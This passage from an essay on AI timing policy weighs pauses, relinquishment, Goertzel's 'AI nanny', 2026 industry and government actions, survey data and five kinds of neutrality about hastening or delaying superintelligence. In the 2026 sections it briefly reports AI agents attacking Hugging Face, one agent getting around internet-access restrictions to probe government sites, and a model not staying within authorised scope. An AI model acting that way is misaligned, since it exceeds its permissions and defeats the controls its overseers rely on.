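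Bostrom compares three kinds of pause. A leading developer could use up its lead by taking extra precautions until a competitor caught up. He finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself. A government moratorium could last longer, but it brings more risk of bureaucracy, military takeover of the work, and coups by people inside the government. He thinks a moratorium would be more likely to outlast its purpose if it came from a popular movement against AI than if officials introduced it for practical reasons. An international prohibition could avoid the exemptions that push AI into the military, if it covered everyone and inspectors could verify it. But development could not continue anywhere if the ban went on too long, and the institutions enforcing it might become a step towards global totalitarianism.

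Judging by Bostrom's own models, the kind of pause he prefers is often too short. For starting risks of 20% or 50%, the best pause in those models lasted 1.3 years, so a developer with a lead of a few months would need help from competitors or governments. He suggests a limited international agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. This could provide the extra year without a permanent world authority.

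### Giving up dangerous knowledge

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, proposed a much broader form of restraint. Joy (2000) warned in *Why the future doesn't need us* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. His worries began in 1998, after he met Kurzweil at a conference. He was most frightened that these technologies might copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Dixon, in *Manifest Technology*, describes Joy's remedy as public discussion and possibly "voluntary relinquishment" of research in these fields.

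Joy took encouragement from the American decision to give up biological weapons and the 1972 treaty that followed. But the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it. Joy accepted that relinquishment would need verification. He wanted scientists to adopt an ethical code and expose colleagues who broke it, which would help in countries where whistle-blowers are safe.

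Kurzweil preferred to give up only the most dangerous applications, a policy he called "fine-grained relinquishment". In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) argued that neither this policy nor abandoning AI altogether was practical. He argued that regulators were too slow to enforce Kurzweil's version, and that if the United States abandoned AI, China and Russia would see a fantastic opportunity.

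### The AI nanny

Goertzel suggested building an "AI nanny" to enforce the delay. It would be as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, which he considered only mildly superhuman. It would control a large force of robots and have access to worldwide surveillance. Its goals would include preventing dangerous technologies, and it would hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Meanwhile, people could work out what kind of singularity they wanted.

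Goertzel (2012), in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, presented such a nanny as one way in which Chalmers's motivational defeaters might come about. He argued for it from five premises: nobody can practicably halt technological progress; small groups will be able to do more and more damage with fewer resources; people will become less able to monitor those groups; a nanny would be much easier to build than an AI likely to produce a good singularity; and a permanent or very long ban on new technologies would be undesirable. He acknowledged that the nanny could also prevent a singularity forever.

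One of the strongest objections to delay is that people would die while they waited. Goertzel's AI nanny would address this, because it would also work to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. But a machine that far above humans would count as superintelligence on many definitions, so his plan would bring about one singularity to postpone a bigger one.

The makers of a nanny AI would also face most of the same dangers. *Nanny AI*, a LessWrong wiki entry, reports an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that building a safe one would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel replied to a similar objection that a machine's goals are easier to keep stable if it does not rapidly improve itself. This is reasonable, but the machine must first have the right goals. One of its goals would be to avoid actions that a strong majority of people would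 oppose if they knew about them in advance, and nobody knows how to specify that precisely. Goertzel accepted that the machine might misinterpret its goals.

He also admitted that installing it would require either one group to impose it on everyone or the great powers to cooperate far more than they do now. Powers that cooperated that closely could probably agree on an ordinary pause. The nanny would then be useful mainly for catching small groups that governments could not find, and it would need near-total surveillance to do so.

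### Changing the order instead of the date

Differential technological development can make superintelligence safer even if its date stays the same. Suppose superintelligence is ten years away, and a launch today would carry a 50% risk. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the risk at launch will be about 17%. If more funding raises that rate to 20%, the risk will be about 5%. At the slower rate, the world would have to wait another 11 years to reach 5%, during which hundreds of millions of people would die.

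Grace suggests moving money and researchers from building more capable systems to understanding the ones that exist. Bostrom thinks developers should share safety methods freely, but that sharing source code and scientific results could make the race between them closer. He expects safety researchers to publish most of their work anyway, so a general increase in openness would speed up other AI research more than safety research.

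Paying for protective research requires no coercion, so even a believer in Nonsuppression could support it. But it is hard to know which research is protective. A method that reveals how a model reasons might help engineers find a dangerous aim, but it might also help them make the model more capable. Even well-funded safety work can be too slow if it needs long experiments or access to systems that do not yet exist. In those cases, getting protections in place first would still require slowing the dangerous technology.

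### What companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This made the rival argument company policy. A company with a small lead can indeed delay superintelligence only slightly by stopping alone. But if every leading company adopted the same condition, none would pause in a close race, even if they all wanted to.

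In the summer of 2026, companies showed that they could still pause some of their work without a large lead. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) explains that OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

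These pauses were partial and short, and they followed accidents. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting the large run. The pauses show that a company can control its own pace for a few weeks, but not whether it would risk its position by delaying for a year.

The pauses also provide little evidence about the pace of AI progress worldwide. Two weeks of progress at the recent rate adds about half a point on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Editions of the index can differ by nearly that much, so it could not show whether the pauses delayed anything.

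OpenAI went further in September, pausing training of its latest models after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) then reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

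Shelving a finished product is costly, and it is good evidence that a company can refuse to release a system it considers unsafe. But a company can keep a model from the public and still use it to build the next one, so delaying a release does not necessarily delay superintelligence. The wider halt to training and use was the step that could slow progress towards an intelligence explosion.

OpenAI's competitors kept going after it paused. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. The rival argument predicts this, although both companies must have done most of the work before the pause, and it does not show that they would have refused a joint halt. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that his company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down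 (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026).

### What the US government did

The US government could slow several leading companies at once, but it chose not to. CBS News and the Associated Press reported in late September that President Trump had promised never to "stifle" AI and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (NDTV Profit, September 2026) described the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

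His refusal made an American moratorium unlikely for now. It does not show that a moratorium would fail, because the government still has the power to impose one. Other policies may already be changing the date. Bostrom points out that limits on chip exports, taxes on data centres and laws that make it harder to dismiss workers would all probably slow AI somewhat, whatever their purpose. The United States has limited exports of advanced chips to China in various forms since 2022. Such limits could delay China's AI without delaying the world's first superintelligence, if an American company was going to build it anyway.

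A longer delay would probably need both the United States and China. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reported that, after a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence. Neither government agreed to limit development or let inspectors into its data centres. They planned to hold the next exchange by November.

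## What a neutral stance can mean

People who want neither to hasten nor to delay superintelligence may all call themselves neutral, but they hold at least five different positions, which can put them on opposite sides of a vote. The curve *V*(*t*), the expected value of the future if superintelligence arrives at date *t*, helps to distinguish these positions. Indifference, approval of the present pace and suspended judgement are beliefs about the curve's shape near the default date, *t*₀. Abstention and neutrality of office are rules about how to behave, whatever the curve's shape.

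### Beliefs about the curve

Indifference is the belief that the curve is flat near the default date, so that *V*(*t*) is about equal to *V*(*t*₀) for every date the person could bring about. Suppose the head of a charitable foundation concludes that the harm from deaths during each year of delay is about equal to the benefit from added safety. She spends the foundation's money on malaria instead of trying to change the date. She would support a pause if a senator offered to double the government's malaria budget in return, and she would support speeding AI up for the same offer.

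To approve of the present pace is to believe that the curve peaks at the default date, so earlier and later dates would both be worse. A regulator who oversees the training of large AI models might believe this because she thinks companies are going slowly enough to test their systems and fast enough for patients to get new medicines soon. She would oppose both a moratorium and a subsidy for bigger data centres. If a chip shortage delayed superintelligence by two years, she would want to make up the lost time, while the head of the foundation wouldn't care.

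A model can have a best launch date even when launching a few years earlier or later makes little difference. In the simple survival model with a starting risk of 10%, the best date is year 23. Launching five years too early lowers humanity's chance of survival by about 0.15 percentage points, and launching five years too late lowers it by about 0.1. These differences are small, but 0.1% of the world's population is about 8 million people. Whether someone should count as indifferent therefore depends on how much she thinks is at stake and what she would have to give up to move the date.

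People who favor the present pace can also mean either the default date or today's rate of progress. The two would diverge if AI systems took over more of the research and progress on Epoch AI's capabilities index doubled from today's 14 points a year to 28 without any change in policy. The default date already includes that acceleration, so people who approve of that date accept the faster progress, while those who want to keep today's rate would have to support slowing AI development.

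Someone can see a zero slope at the default date without being neutral, because the slope is zero at the bottom of a dip as well as at a peak or on a flat line. A diplomat might expect superintelligence to arrive during a confrontation between great powers, and think that two years earlier or five years later would be much safer. She would welcome almost any change of date, though she favours neither hastening nor delay in general.

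Suspended judgement means not knowing which way the curve slopes. Suppose a professional forecaster thinks a year's delay is equally likely to raise or lower humanity's chance of survival by four percentage points, and that a year's hastening would have the opposite effect. The expected effect of either change is zero, so at present he has no more reason to act than the head of the foundation. But if research could tell him which possibility is true, he could support the change that raises the chance of survival by four points. He should therefore be eager to pay for that research, though its findings would be of no use to her.

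Another forecaster might refuse to give any odds because he does not trust the models that produce them. Without odds, he has no average to act on. He might also turn down the senator's offer, because a bigger malaria budget matters little compared with a possible loss of four points, and he cannot say how likely that loss is.

### Rules about behaviour

Abstention is the view that one should not try to change the date of the singularity, even if an earlier or later date would be better. For example, the owner of a company that makes lenses for every advanced chip factory might believe that a five-year delay would be better for nearly everyone, and be able to cause one by refusing to sell. She abstains if she keeps selling because she thinks nobody has the right to choose the date for eight billion people.

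What abstention requires depends on what counts as doing nothing. The lens maker's ordinary sales already help AI to advance, and if she closed her factory to avoid influencing the date of a singularity, she would delay it. She therefore cannot follow a rule against affecting the date at all, only one against acting *in order to* change it.

Someone who dislikes every available way of slowing AI is not an abstainer. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies and universities, some of whom explained why certain remedies might be worse than the problem. A person who thinks this may still believe that the curve rises after the default date, and unlike the lens maker, she would support a delay if somebody found a better way to bring it about.

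Neutrality of office applies to people who have a view about the date but think they should not act on it in their jobs. A civil servant in a technology ministry might want a long delay, but when the minister asks for the best case for building data centres faster, he writes it as well as he can. He still votes for a party that promises a pause, and if he resigned he could campaign for one. The lens maker would do neither, because her rule applies to everything she does, not only her work.

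### What each of them would do

Suppose parliament is considering a two-year halt that would cost nothing apart from its effect on the date.

| Person | Support the halt? | Try to undo an accidental two-year delay? | Pay to find out whether delay helps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of a foundation (indifference) | Only in return for something else she wants | No | No |
| Regulator (approval of the present pace) | No, she would oppose it | Yes | Only if she doubts her own view |
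| Forecaster (suspended judgement) | Not until he knows more | Not until he knows more | Yes |
| Lens maker (abstention) | No, but she would not oppose it either | No | No, because the answer would not change what she does |
| Civil servant (neutrality of office) | As a voter, yes; at work, only on instructions | Only on instructions | Yes, if ministers need the advice |

The regulator would side with the accelerationists in this debate, though she would oppose them over the data-centre subsidy. The lens maker would object to the regulator's lobbying as much as to anyone else's. The civil servant might draft a speech against the halt at work while personally hoping that the halt passes.

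### Disbelief, inattention and mixed views

The organisers of the 2009 Singularity Summit, whom Treder quotes, contrasted people who welcome the singularity and work to hasten it with those who consider it "dangerous, undesirable, or unlikely". The second group combines people who object to the singularity with people who doubt it will happen. Someone who thinks it dangerous may want to delay it, but someone who thinks it impossible isn't neutral about its timing, because they don't believe there is anything to hasten or delay.

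People who don't believe in a technological singularity can still have strong opinions about how fast AI should develop. Some may want to slow it down to protect jobs, and others may want to speed it up to discover new medicines.

Partial doubt, such as Thorstad's about an intelligence explosion, does not make people neutral either. Suppose a sceptic gives an explosion a 10% chance and thinks that, if one is coming, a year's delay would raise humanity's chance of survival by two percentage points. The expected gain from delay is then 0.2 percentage points. That is a tenth of what someone certain of an explosion would expect, but it still favours delay. Other effects of slower AI, such as the later arrival of new medicines, will carry more weight for the sceptic than for the believer and could outweigh the gain.

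Complete disbelief seems to be rare among AI researchers. In 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers about the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was that the argument had an "even chance" of being broadly correct. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of outperforming them at every task, and a 60% chance that it would be within thirty years. Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, four of them (3.9%) thought AGI could not be built and three (2.9%) thought AI would never improve itself.

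Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of AI companies were, but 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

Many people outside the field have never thought about when superintelligence should arrive. A plumber who hasn't may give a pollster the same answer as a forecaster who has looked at the evidence, which is that he doesn't know. But the forecaster can say what would change his mind, while the plumber might form a firm opinion after a ten-minute conversation.

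Cannon's neutrality instead concerns whether the singularity deserves support as such. He argues that it is only a range of possibilities, neither good nor evil in itself, and that it would be immoral to advocate it for its own sake. This position leaves open whether an earlier singularity would be better than a later one, and Cannon does have preferences about timing. He writes that it would be wonderful if humans could become a compassionate superintelligence as soon as some people expect the singularity.

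Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth" can look neutral too, because a single curve cannot represent it. Suppose a company builds its system two years early and then tests it for two years. It launches on the default date, but it has worked hard to change the timing of both steps. Anyone who holds this view should disagree with both the head of the foundation, who says that the timetable does not matter, and the regulator, who defends the existing timetable.

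### Rejecting the arguments on both sides

Finding fault with every argument for haste and every argument for delay doesn't leave neutrality as the only option. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, just as a man may have been at the scene of a crime even if the witness who claimed to see him there lied. Yudkowsky was probably wrong in 2000 that people had to build AI quickly so that it would arrive before nanotechnology, but the deaths of 170,000 people each day could still be a reason for haste.

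Most objections weaken an argument without refuting it, and this changes the best date for superintelligence more often than it makes the date matter less. In Bostrom's worked example, someone who thinks superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life should wait about 19.5 years instead of 9.4. But if superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 30 years, that person should still want it about a decade sooner.

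Objections that weaken both sides by the same proportion leave the stronger side ahead. Suppose a year's delay gains five points through safer AI and loses two through deaths and other dangers. If objections halve both figures, delay is still ahead by one and a half points.

Each kind of neutrality therefore needs its own support. Indifference requires showing that the effects of changing the date are small or cancel out. Approval of the present pace is harder to establish, because the curve has to peak at the particular date that results from investors' budgets, chip supplies and luck. Suspended judgement comes closest to following from the failure of the arguments, since a person left without any good ones may have no idea of the slope. But she still has to check that nothing else she believes implies a direction. Abstention and neutrality of office do not depend on the slope, so refuting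 arguments about it cannot support them.

### What pace people prefer

The AI Impacts survey of researchers who publish at leading conferences and journals has included a question about pace since 2023. Grace and colleagues asked respondents what "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make them feel "most optimistic for humanity's future", and told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally. This assumption removes the worry that careful developers would fall behind careless ones, so even a researcher who opposed an American pause for fear of China getting ahead could answer "slower".

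Only 675 of the 2,778 participants in the 2023 survey answered this question, according to the summary *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. About 27% of them, or some 180 people, chose the current speed. AI Impacts asked the question again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2024 shares in this table come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, and add up to 97%.

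| Preferred rate of progress | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower | 35% (5% "much slower") | 34% (9% "much slower") |
| Current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Faster | 38% | 34% |

The two-point rise in support for the current speed is too small to mean much, since the 2023 figure alone, based on 675 answers, has a margin of error of about three points. The "much slower" group remained a small minority, but its growth is more notable.

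In 2024, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got answers from about 10% of them. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from. The answers also came long before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so opinions may have changed since.

Of the five kinds of neutrality, approval of the present pace best fits the answer "current speed". The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is* described the 27% who chose it as considering the current pace appropriate. But the five options ranged from "much slower" to "much faster" and did not include "it makes no difference" or "I don't know". The indifferent head of the foundation and the undecided forecaster might both have picked the middle option.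 So might someone who wanted two years of very fast progress followed by a three-year pause, since the average over five years could be close to the current speed.

Respondents were asked what would make them optimistic, not what anyone should do, so abstainers and neutral officials could have given any answer. The lens maker could honestly answer "somewhat slower" and the civil servant "much slower". The 27% therefore probably includes people who do not approve of the present pace, and it misses some who are neutral in other ways, so it is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of neutral researchers.

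A preference for the current speed also doesn't imply that a researcher thinks AI is safe. In the 2024 survey, 51% gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, but only 34% preferred slower progress. Even if everyone who preferred slower progress also gave such an estimate, at least 17% of researchers saw that much danger and did not choose "slower". These views can be consistent, because the case for delay depends on whether the risk would fall with time rather than on how high it is. Most researchers weren't neutral about safety work either, since 72% wanted society to do more of it.

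The 2026 polls used different questions. Playtech reports that nearly 40% of the 103 researchers in the Cybernews survey wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in what appears to be the same survey favoured slowing or stopping it. If it is the same survey, more than a tenth wanted a complete stop, which AI Impacts did not offer as an answer. Even with a random sample, the margin of error for 103 people would be nearly ten points. Cybernews also asked what should happen, so an abstainer who hoped for slower progress might have said no.

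The American public is much less divided than the researchers. In a YouGov poll for *The Economist*, 71% of Americans said that AI was developing too quickly (Çelebi, 2026, *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly*). This is weak evidence of their views on superintelligence, because they may have been thinking of the jobs of low-paid workers, which Çelebi describes as a growing worry.

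Pollsters could separate the five kinds of neutrality with three questions. The first two would ask whether the world would be better or worse off if superintelligence came five years earlier, and if it came five years later. Someone indifferent would answer "about the same" to both, someone who approved of the present pace would answer "worse" to both, and someone who had suspended judgement would say they didn't know. The third would ask whether respondents would change the date if they could do so without risk or sacrifice, first as private individuals and then as part of their jobs. An abstainer with a clear preference would refuse both times, and a neutral official would refuse only at work.

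## Whether neutrality can be justified

Neutrality about whether to hasten or delay a singularity needs a defence even if the arguments on both sides are inconclusive, because leaving the expected date alone could lead to as many deaths as moving it the wrong way. A defence that justifies neutrality for a civil servant may not justify it for a minister or the owner of a chip company.

### Indifference and the long run

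The best argument for indifference is that faster progress may leave the distant future unchanged. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made this argument in *On progress and prosperity* (2014), replying to people who infer from history that faster progress must be good. He agrees that better technology has greatly improved people's lives but points out that growth has to stop eventually. After 10,000 years of growth at 2% a year, the world economy would be about 10^86 times larger, and the Milky Way contains only about 10^68 atoms. Christiano expects progress to level off long before human history ends, and people born after that would live about equally well no matter how early it happened. Replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would have made the nineteenth century more enjoyable, but the same things would have followed a hundred years sooner.

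This would not be true if humanity had to face some danger on a fixed date, because a more advanced civilisation would be better prepared. A commenter suggested asteroids, volcanoes and contact with aliens as examples. Christiano put the combined risk from these below 0.01% a year, and the commenter replied that even 0.01% a year adds up to about 10% over a thousand years. But being a year ahead spares humanity at most one year of that risk, so it raises the chance of survival by no more than 0.01 percentage points. Christiano thinks the dangers that people create matter far more, and faster progress brings those forward along with the means of coping with them.

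In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord showed that the value of faster progress depends on what ends human history. If the end comes on a fixed date, for example when the sun burns out, making all progress happen a year earlier replaces one year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the final quality, which could be much higher. If progress itself causes the end, for example through a weapon that anyone can build, the end also comes a year earlier, so humanity loses a year and gets nothing in return. Ord compares this loss to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better.

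In the following timeline, history has six years left by default. Life improves until the fourth year and then levels off, as Christiano expects.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| A year ahead, end fixed | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 21 |
| A year ahead, end moves too | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | – | 17 |

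With a fixed end, the last three years are the same as before, but the total still rises by three points. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* gives the general rule that an advance of *δ* years adds about (*v*ₑ − *v*₀) × *δ* if the end is fixed and subtracts about *v*₀ × *δ* if the end moves too, where *v*₀ is the present quality of life and *v*ₑ the final one. The rule doesn't depend on the length of history, so in a future of a billion years the gain would still be three points, while a small cut in the risk of extinction would be worth millions. Christiano is therefore right that speed matters much less than survival, but the value of speed is not zero.

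The gain and the loss cancel out only if the chance that the end is fixed equals *v*₀/*v*ₑ, which is 25% in the timeline. Ord mentions a future whose final years are ten times as good as the present ones, in which case any chance above 10% makes advancing progress worthwhile on average. Someone who is indifferent for this reason has to believe that the chance is very close to the break-even point, and nobody knows enough about the end of history to say that. Ord himself does not claim that advancing progress is good or bad.

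Ord's question also differs from the question of when to build superintelligence. He imagines everything advancing together, including safety research, laws and moral ideas. A company that finishes its system a year early advances one technology without the rest, which is more likely to change how history ends. Ord calls deliberate changes of this kind differential progress and says they need a separate argument.

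The launch date would matter even if safety research achieved nothing and the risk stayed at 20% whatever the date. Suppose the survivors of a launch would live at quality 4 until the sun burned out. Launching a year earlier would replace a year at quality 1 with an 80% chance of a year at quality 4, which has an expected value of 3.2, so haste would be better. If the good period after a launch would instead last a fixed number of years, launching earlier would lose a year at quality 1 and gain nothing, so delay would be better.

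Christiano thinks faster AI progress would be a huge boon for people alive today, and finds it painful to argue against giving it priority. But he thinks people can do more good by improving the direction of progress, which he considers about ten times as important as its speed. This justifies a modest kind of indifference. The head of a foundation may reasonably ignore the date of a singularity when she plans her budget if she counts future generations, has little influence over the date and can pay for safety research instead. She has no good reason to ignore it if she finds a cheap way to change it.

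### The present pace and the reversal test

Someone who approves of the present pace must believe that both a faster and a slower pace would be worse. Bostrom and Ord (2006) devised a test for such beliefs in *The Reversal Test*, which discusses safe methods of raising human intelligence. Many people oppose these methods because they expect bad consequences, and most of them would also oppose lowering intelligence. Bostrom and Ord argue that anyone who thinks a change in either direction would be bad should explain why the present level is best. Without an explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one.

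Experiments give some support to the suspicion. In one study they describe, electricity customers in California chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, about 60% chose to keep it and only 6% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Among customers with the less reliable service, 58% chose to keep it and 6% wanted the reliable one. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but it is hard to believe that so many people already had the service that suited them best.

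The reversal test relies on the idea that if a quantity can take many values and few of them are better than their neighbours, its actual value is unlikely to be one of those few. The LessWrong entry *Reversal test* quotes Bostrom and Ord's concession that people can often meet the challenge. Bostrom and Ord discuss several ways to do so, each of which has a counterpart in the debate about AI.

One reply is that evolution may already have found the best balance. A bigger brain, for example, needs more food and makes birth more dangerous. Defenders of the present pace could say that competition among AI companies has produced a similar balance between speed and care. But market prices reflect only the costs and benefits that fall on buyers and sellers. A company worth a trillion dollars can lose at most a trillion dollars. If each of the world's 8.3 billion lives were worth only a million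 dollars, extinction would cost over 8,000 times as much. The owners would die too, so they have some reason to be careful, but they are a tiny fraction of the people at risk.

Companies also receive only part of the benefit when their products lead to new medicines, which could make them too slow. The two distortions might cancel out, but nothing in the market ensures that they do. Natural selection finds a balance by eliminating failures over many generations. Competition can similarly eliminate a company that releases a faulty chatbot, but no correction is possible after a mistake that kills everyone.

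Another reply is that changing the pace would itself cause harm. Slowing down could leave expensive data centres idle, speeding up could take scarce electricity from homes and hospitals, and Bostrom lists other ways that a pause could backfire. These harms are real, and they may make a change not worthwhile even if another pace would have been better from the start. But a small one-off harm can't justify keeping a pace that is much worse than the alternative.

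Bostrom and Ord's second test, the double reversal test, helps to separate these two claims. Suppose a newly published algorithm seems likely to bring superintelligence forward by two years, and a regulator limits training runs to keep the original date. A year later the algorithm turns out to be useless, so the limits now delay superintelligence past that date. If she thinks the original date is best, she should lift them. If she would rather keep them, she prefers a later date, and she probably opposed limits before because of the burden of introducing them.

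A third reply is that changing the pace of AI progress might have effects that nobody has foreseen. This is a good reason to leave a stable system alone, but the current situation is not stable. At the present pace, more powerful AI systems arrive every few months, and nobody has experience of living with those either.

Defenders of neutrality have a better argument if they claim that a steady pace is itself valuable. Ord considers the claim that the world is most stable when the economy grows by 3 to 5% a year, because societies that stop growing collapse. He finds it plausible, but notes that it would favour speeding up growth at 2% and perhaps slowing it at 5%. A defender of today's pace would have to find a similar range for AI and show that the current pace falls within it. Ord adds that if progress also brings humanity's end closer, this argument can show at most that people need to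 take that risk to avoid collapse.

The present pace is easiest to defend as a compromise. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, about a third wanted faster progress and about a third wanted slower, so the median answer was the current speed. If those researchers had to agree on one pace, many would accept the current one as their second choice. This is a reason for a committee to adopt the present pace until someone makes a better case for another. Its members can agree to it without believing that the default date is the best one for the future, and the survey is not evidence that it is.

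### Not knowing which way the curve slopes

Suspended judgement seems more modest, because a person can admit that she doesn't know whether an earlier singularity would be better. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that nobody can know the long-run consequences of even ordinary acts. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares the life of a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Almost any act changes who meets whom and which children are born, so its foreseeable effects may be a tiny part of all its effects.

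Changing the date of superintelligence would certainly change which people are born later, but this is as likely to prevent a tyrant as to produce one. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves called such cases simple cluelessness, and argued that people can ignore effects that they have no more reason to expect to be good than bad. Ord similarly argues that speeding up progress would probably have large chaotic effects, but that only a predictable change in the quality or length of the future could support doing it.

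Greaves thought complex cluelessness was the real difficulty. It arises when there are good reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. A year's delay might give engineers time to fix a dangerous fault, or it might let a less careful country take the lead. These possibilities are not symmetrical, so nobody can assume that they cancel out.

Not knowing whether delay would help or harm does not imply that its expected value is zero. Suppose a forecaster thinks delay is equally likely to raise the chance of survival by six percentage points or lower it by two. She does not know whether delay would help, but its average effect is a gain of two points, so she should favour it. The average would be zero only if the possible gain and loss were equal.

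A forecaster in Greaves's difficult cases might say only that the chance of delay helping is between 30% and 70%. If delay would gain or lose four points, its expected effect is between a loss of 1.6 points and a gain of 1.6. A bonus of 0.1 points barely shifts this range, which still includes both losses and gains, so he can't use it to decide what to do. He has suspended judgement in a stronger sense than someone who has calculated an expected effect of zero.

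Nobody can justify neutrality just by saying that the future is unpredictable. Bostrom and Ord note that people can neither foresee all the consequences of an act nor be sure how good those consequences would be. They point out that this is also true of getting married or supporting a major social reform, yet some marriages and reforms are wiser than others. A person who suspends judgement about AI but confidently recommends changes to the school system needs to explain what makes AI different.

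In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2020) examines the objection that the distant future is so hard to predict that people should decide mainly on short-term grounds. If the objection is right, the decision depends mainly on deaths from ageing and the risk of a failed launch over the next few decades. These effects rarely balance exactly, so anyone who accepts the objection would have reason to favour haste or delay rather than neutrality.

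In a talk about the paper, Tarsney said that concern for the far future mostly survives the objection in his model, with two important reservations. The value of trying to influence the far future may come largely from tiny chances of enormous benefits, and it may be wiser to plan for thousands or millions of years than for billions. Someone who distrusts calculations based on such chances therefore has some reason to doubt the largest claims made for delay, though the extinction of everyone alive would be a disaster on any of these timescales.

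In 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander disagreed on their blogs about whether deep uncertainty is a reason to go ahead with AI. Cowen argued in March that nobody can foresee where AI will lead, just as nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press. He considered every specific prediction, including human extinction, a remote possibility, and he recommended going ahead. Alexander replied a few days later that this was a "safe uncertainty fallacy", inferring "it will be fine" from "we can't predict anything". If astronomers saw a huge alien spaceship approaching the Earth, he argued, people would have no idea what would happen, and they would hardly find that reassuring.

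Alexander is right that uncertainty alone doesn't make extinction unlikely. He suggested that someone with no information about a claim should give it a 50% chance. This is a useful reply to people who treat "unproven" as "nearly impossible", but it isn't a reliable way to estimate a probability, because the answer depends on how people divide the possibilities. If the two outcomes are survival and extinction, extinction gets a half. Counting survival under a permanent dictatorship as a separate outcome reduces that to a third.

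Cowen also had reasons that did not depend on uncertainty. He feared that hostile powers would take the lead if the West held back, and he thought the unusual calm of recent decades was ending anyway. These are predictions that people can test against evidence, and if Cowen can make them, others can make predictions about dangerous machines. If nobody can predict anything, Cowen must also drop his warning about hostile powers, and the uncertainty supports going ahead no more than it supports stopping.

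Suspending judgement is reasonable for a person who has looked at the evidence, finds that her odds vary widely with assumptions she can't check, and has no decision to make soon. It is harder to maintain for a legislator who must vote for or against a delay without knowing whether it would help, since the default has the same effects whether or not she calls it neutral. She can look for the option that is easiest to reverse. That may be a short pause with a fixed end, if people would learn something during it, or continued development, if she thinks a pause would be hard to end.

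### Abstaining from influence

A person who abstains may have a clear view about the best date for a singularity but think she should not act on it. A common defence of abstaining is that a single person makes no difference. Ord estimates that moving all human progress forward by a year might take about a year of work by everyone on Earth. On that estimate, the average person's work for a year advances progress by about four thousandths of a second.

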